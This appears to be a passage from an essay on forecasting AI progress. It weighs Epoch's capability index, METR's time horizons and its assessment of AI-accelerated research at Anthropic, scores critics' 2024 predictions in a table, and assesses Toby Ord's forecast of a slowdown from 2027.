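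The index also has no natural unit. *General capability*, an online essay, compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. An analyst could remove the bend by stretching the index's scale below 130 and compressing it above, without changing the order of the models or the dates of the records. The "90% faster" figure therefore depends on Epoch's scale, and other reasonable scales would give different figures.

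METR's time horizon is measured in a real unit, human working time. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch found a bend in these data too, with growth about 40% faster after October 2024.

The time horizon is least precise for the best models. In the METR results that Epoch used, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, with an interval from 2.5 to 10 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. This elevenfold range can hide a large change in the trend. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

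### The critics of 2024, two years later

Marcus saw a pattern of excuses in the same sequence of laws that the optimists considered. He compared it to an old rule among fans that the even-numbered Star Trek films are the good ones, which eventually failed.

A few weeks before Nadella's speech, Altman had likened the discovery of the scaling results to finding "a new square in the periodic table". Marcus's serious complaint is that when the bigger models disappointed, the industry kept the word "scaling" but dropped the precise predictions. If any new source of improvement can count as the next law, no result could show that scaling had ended.

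That is a good objection to using the succession as a theory, but a poor guide to how much AI will improve, because progress can continue without a theory of it. Marcus also wrote that the law for training "isn't really holding anymore", and public evidence hasn't supported that claim. He was more accurate about o1, guessing that its method would work best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can produce plenty of reliable synthetic data.

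In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues made the related argument that industry insiders were guessing like everyone else, and that commercial interests influenced their guesses. After years of promising that larger models would keep improving, many industry leaders began within weeks to present test-time compute as the way forward, although very little new information had come out in between. Narayanan and colleagues thought o1 let companies save face, because the companies could admit to trouble with pretraining while announcing a switch to something better. The critics also thought unpublished results gave insiders a lead of a few months at most, too little to matter in a three-year forecast.

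DeepSeek's R1 supports the figure of a few months, since it came close to o1's results four months after o1-preview. The evidence about insiders' foresight is mixed. Noam Brown was already arguing for more compute per answer in February 2023, before he joined OpenAI, and Altman's "there is no wall" has held up. But an outsider in 2024 could not reliably distinguish those statements from equally confident ones that proved wrong, such as years of promises about self-driving cars.

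Narayanan and colleagues also wrote down enough expectations of their own to score.

| Expectation in December 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to call the scaling of models dead | OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 | Right |
| Test-time compute brings rapid gains at first | Epoch's index rises 14 points a year for reasoning models, against 6 for others | Right |
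| Gains are uneven, and best where answers are checkable | Mathematics and programming sped up, WeirdML didn't | Mostly right |
| Reasoning models can be made to work as agents | o3's time horizon was three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right |
| Gains are less predictable than before | Record scores lie close to a straight line | Wrong for the average |
| Unclear whether millions of tokens help on real problems | Agents kept improving at cybersecurity tasks beyond 100 million tokens | They do, on some problems |
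| Algorithms matter more than hardware | Both improved fast | Unclear |

The prediction in the fourth row was riskier than it looks now. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38% on a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research, while o1-mini scored only 24%. Narayanan and colleagues attributed o1-mini's lower score to unsuitable prompts and a lack of training with tools, and thought both problems were fairly easy to fix.

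They were wrong to expect unpredictable progress, at least for the average across skills. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record on Epoch's index, and all of them scored within 2.2 points of the trend line. Epoch fitted the line to those same scores, so they would be somewhat close to it anyway, but erratic progress would have left much larger gaps. Individual skills may still be as unpredictable as they expected. Epoch's measures also provide little evidence about writing and translation, where they thought extra thinking would help least.

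Overall, the critics of insiders' forecasts predicted AI progress rather well. They got its direction and unevenness right by asking which tasks have checkable answers, without relying on a general tendency for new laws to appear.

### AI research as a possible next source of gains

Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up again in late 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data on models, compute and the use of AI in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of Epoch's index. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80%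 of the acceleration to the use of AI, but were very uncertain about that estimate.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the speed-up.

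The public data can't settle the matter either. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

People have discussed AI improving AI for decades, so this candidate was foreseen, but some researchers didn't expect an effect this large. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. METR's figure describes a change in a trend over time. It isn't yet a resource law, because it doesn't measure how much more progress a developer would get by doubling AI labour.

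### Ord's forecast of slowing

In 2026, Toby Ord predicted that AI progress would slow noticeably from 2027 onwards, and at most slightly before then. He thought companies could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and could then afford roughly another tenfold. He expected engineering improvements and new data centres to help for a while too, after which further growth would be harder. He suggested that scaling might then matter about half as much as before, but allowed that someone could find a new input to scale.

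Ord also doubts that benchmarks would fully show a slowdown. Companies train their models on the kinds of checkable tasks found in benchmarks, so scores have become less representative of performance on other tasks. A measure that ignores cost, like METR's time horizon, can keep rising simply because companies spend more on each task.

The results for 2026 can't refute a forecast about 2027. METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence against the forecast, since METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. But Infobae also reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

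Lindy's law is more compatible with Ord's view than Alexander's essays suggest. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the median wait before a mysterious trend changes shape is the time since its last change, and he counts from the start of the scaling era in 2019. On Epoch's index, however, the trend last changed in 2024. Counting from o1-preview, the current trend was 20 months old in May 2026, which gives even odds of another change by January 2028. The chance of a change within two years rises from Alexander's 22% to 55%. The formula doesn't give the direction, so the change could as easily be the acceleration METR reported as the slowdown Ord expects.

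### Forecasting across a change

Extrapolating the overall trend has worked well between changes. In November 2025 the record on Epoch's index was 154.0. Adding 15.5 points a year gives 162.6 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Epoch sometimes recalculates the index, so a match this close is partly luck. This forecast didn't require knowing how much of the gain would come from pretraining, RL or longer thinking.

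The same method failed across the change of 2024. Starting from 130 in June 2024 and adding the earlier 8.3 points a year gives 146.4 for June 2026, which is 16 points too low. Epoch's later line for models without reasoning training was also too low in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7 and the top of the line's 90% interval was 139.2. An interval that assumes a straight line is much too narrow if a new source of gains may arrive.

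Epoch AI's trend predicts a record of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. If the trend continues unchanged, the record will reach 184 a year later. Lindy's law gives roughly a 30% chance that the trend changes during 2027. The 2024 change slightly more than doubled the slope, so it is reasonable to guess that another change would halve or double it. If that happened at the start of 2027, the record would end the year at about 177 with a halved slope or 198 with a doubled one. A forecast should include both possibilities but put most of the weight near 184.

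Even a halving of the growth rate would take months to detect. If Epoch's interval keeps widening at its current rate, a record growing at half speed from January would stay inside it until about the end of August, so two or three disappointing releases in early 2027 wouldn't establish that Ord was right.

Naming the next law in advance requires different evidence, namely a curve fitted over a range of inputs and then tested beyond that range. Khatri's team did this for RL, though only within single training runs. Nvidia hasn't published such a curve for its agentic law. The slope and ceiling that Tillman defined for compute extrapolation could supply one, and he thinks this kind of scaling may eventually matter more than ordinary test-time scaling. But outsiders lack the training figures needed to measure it in commercial models.
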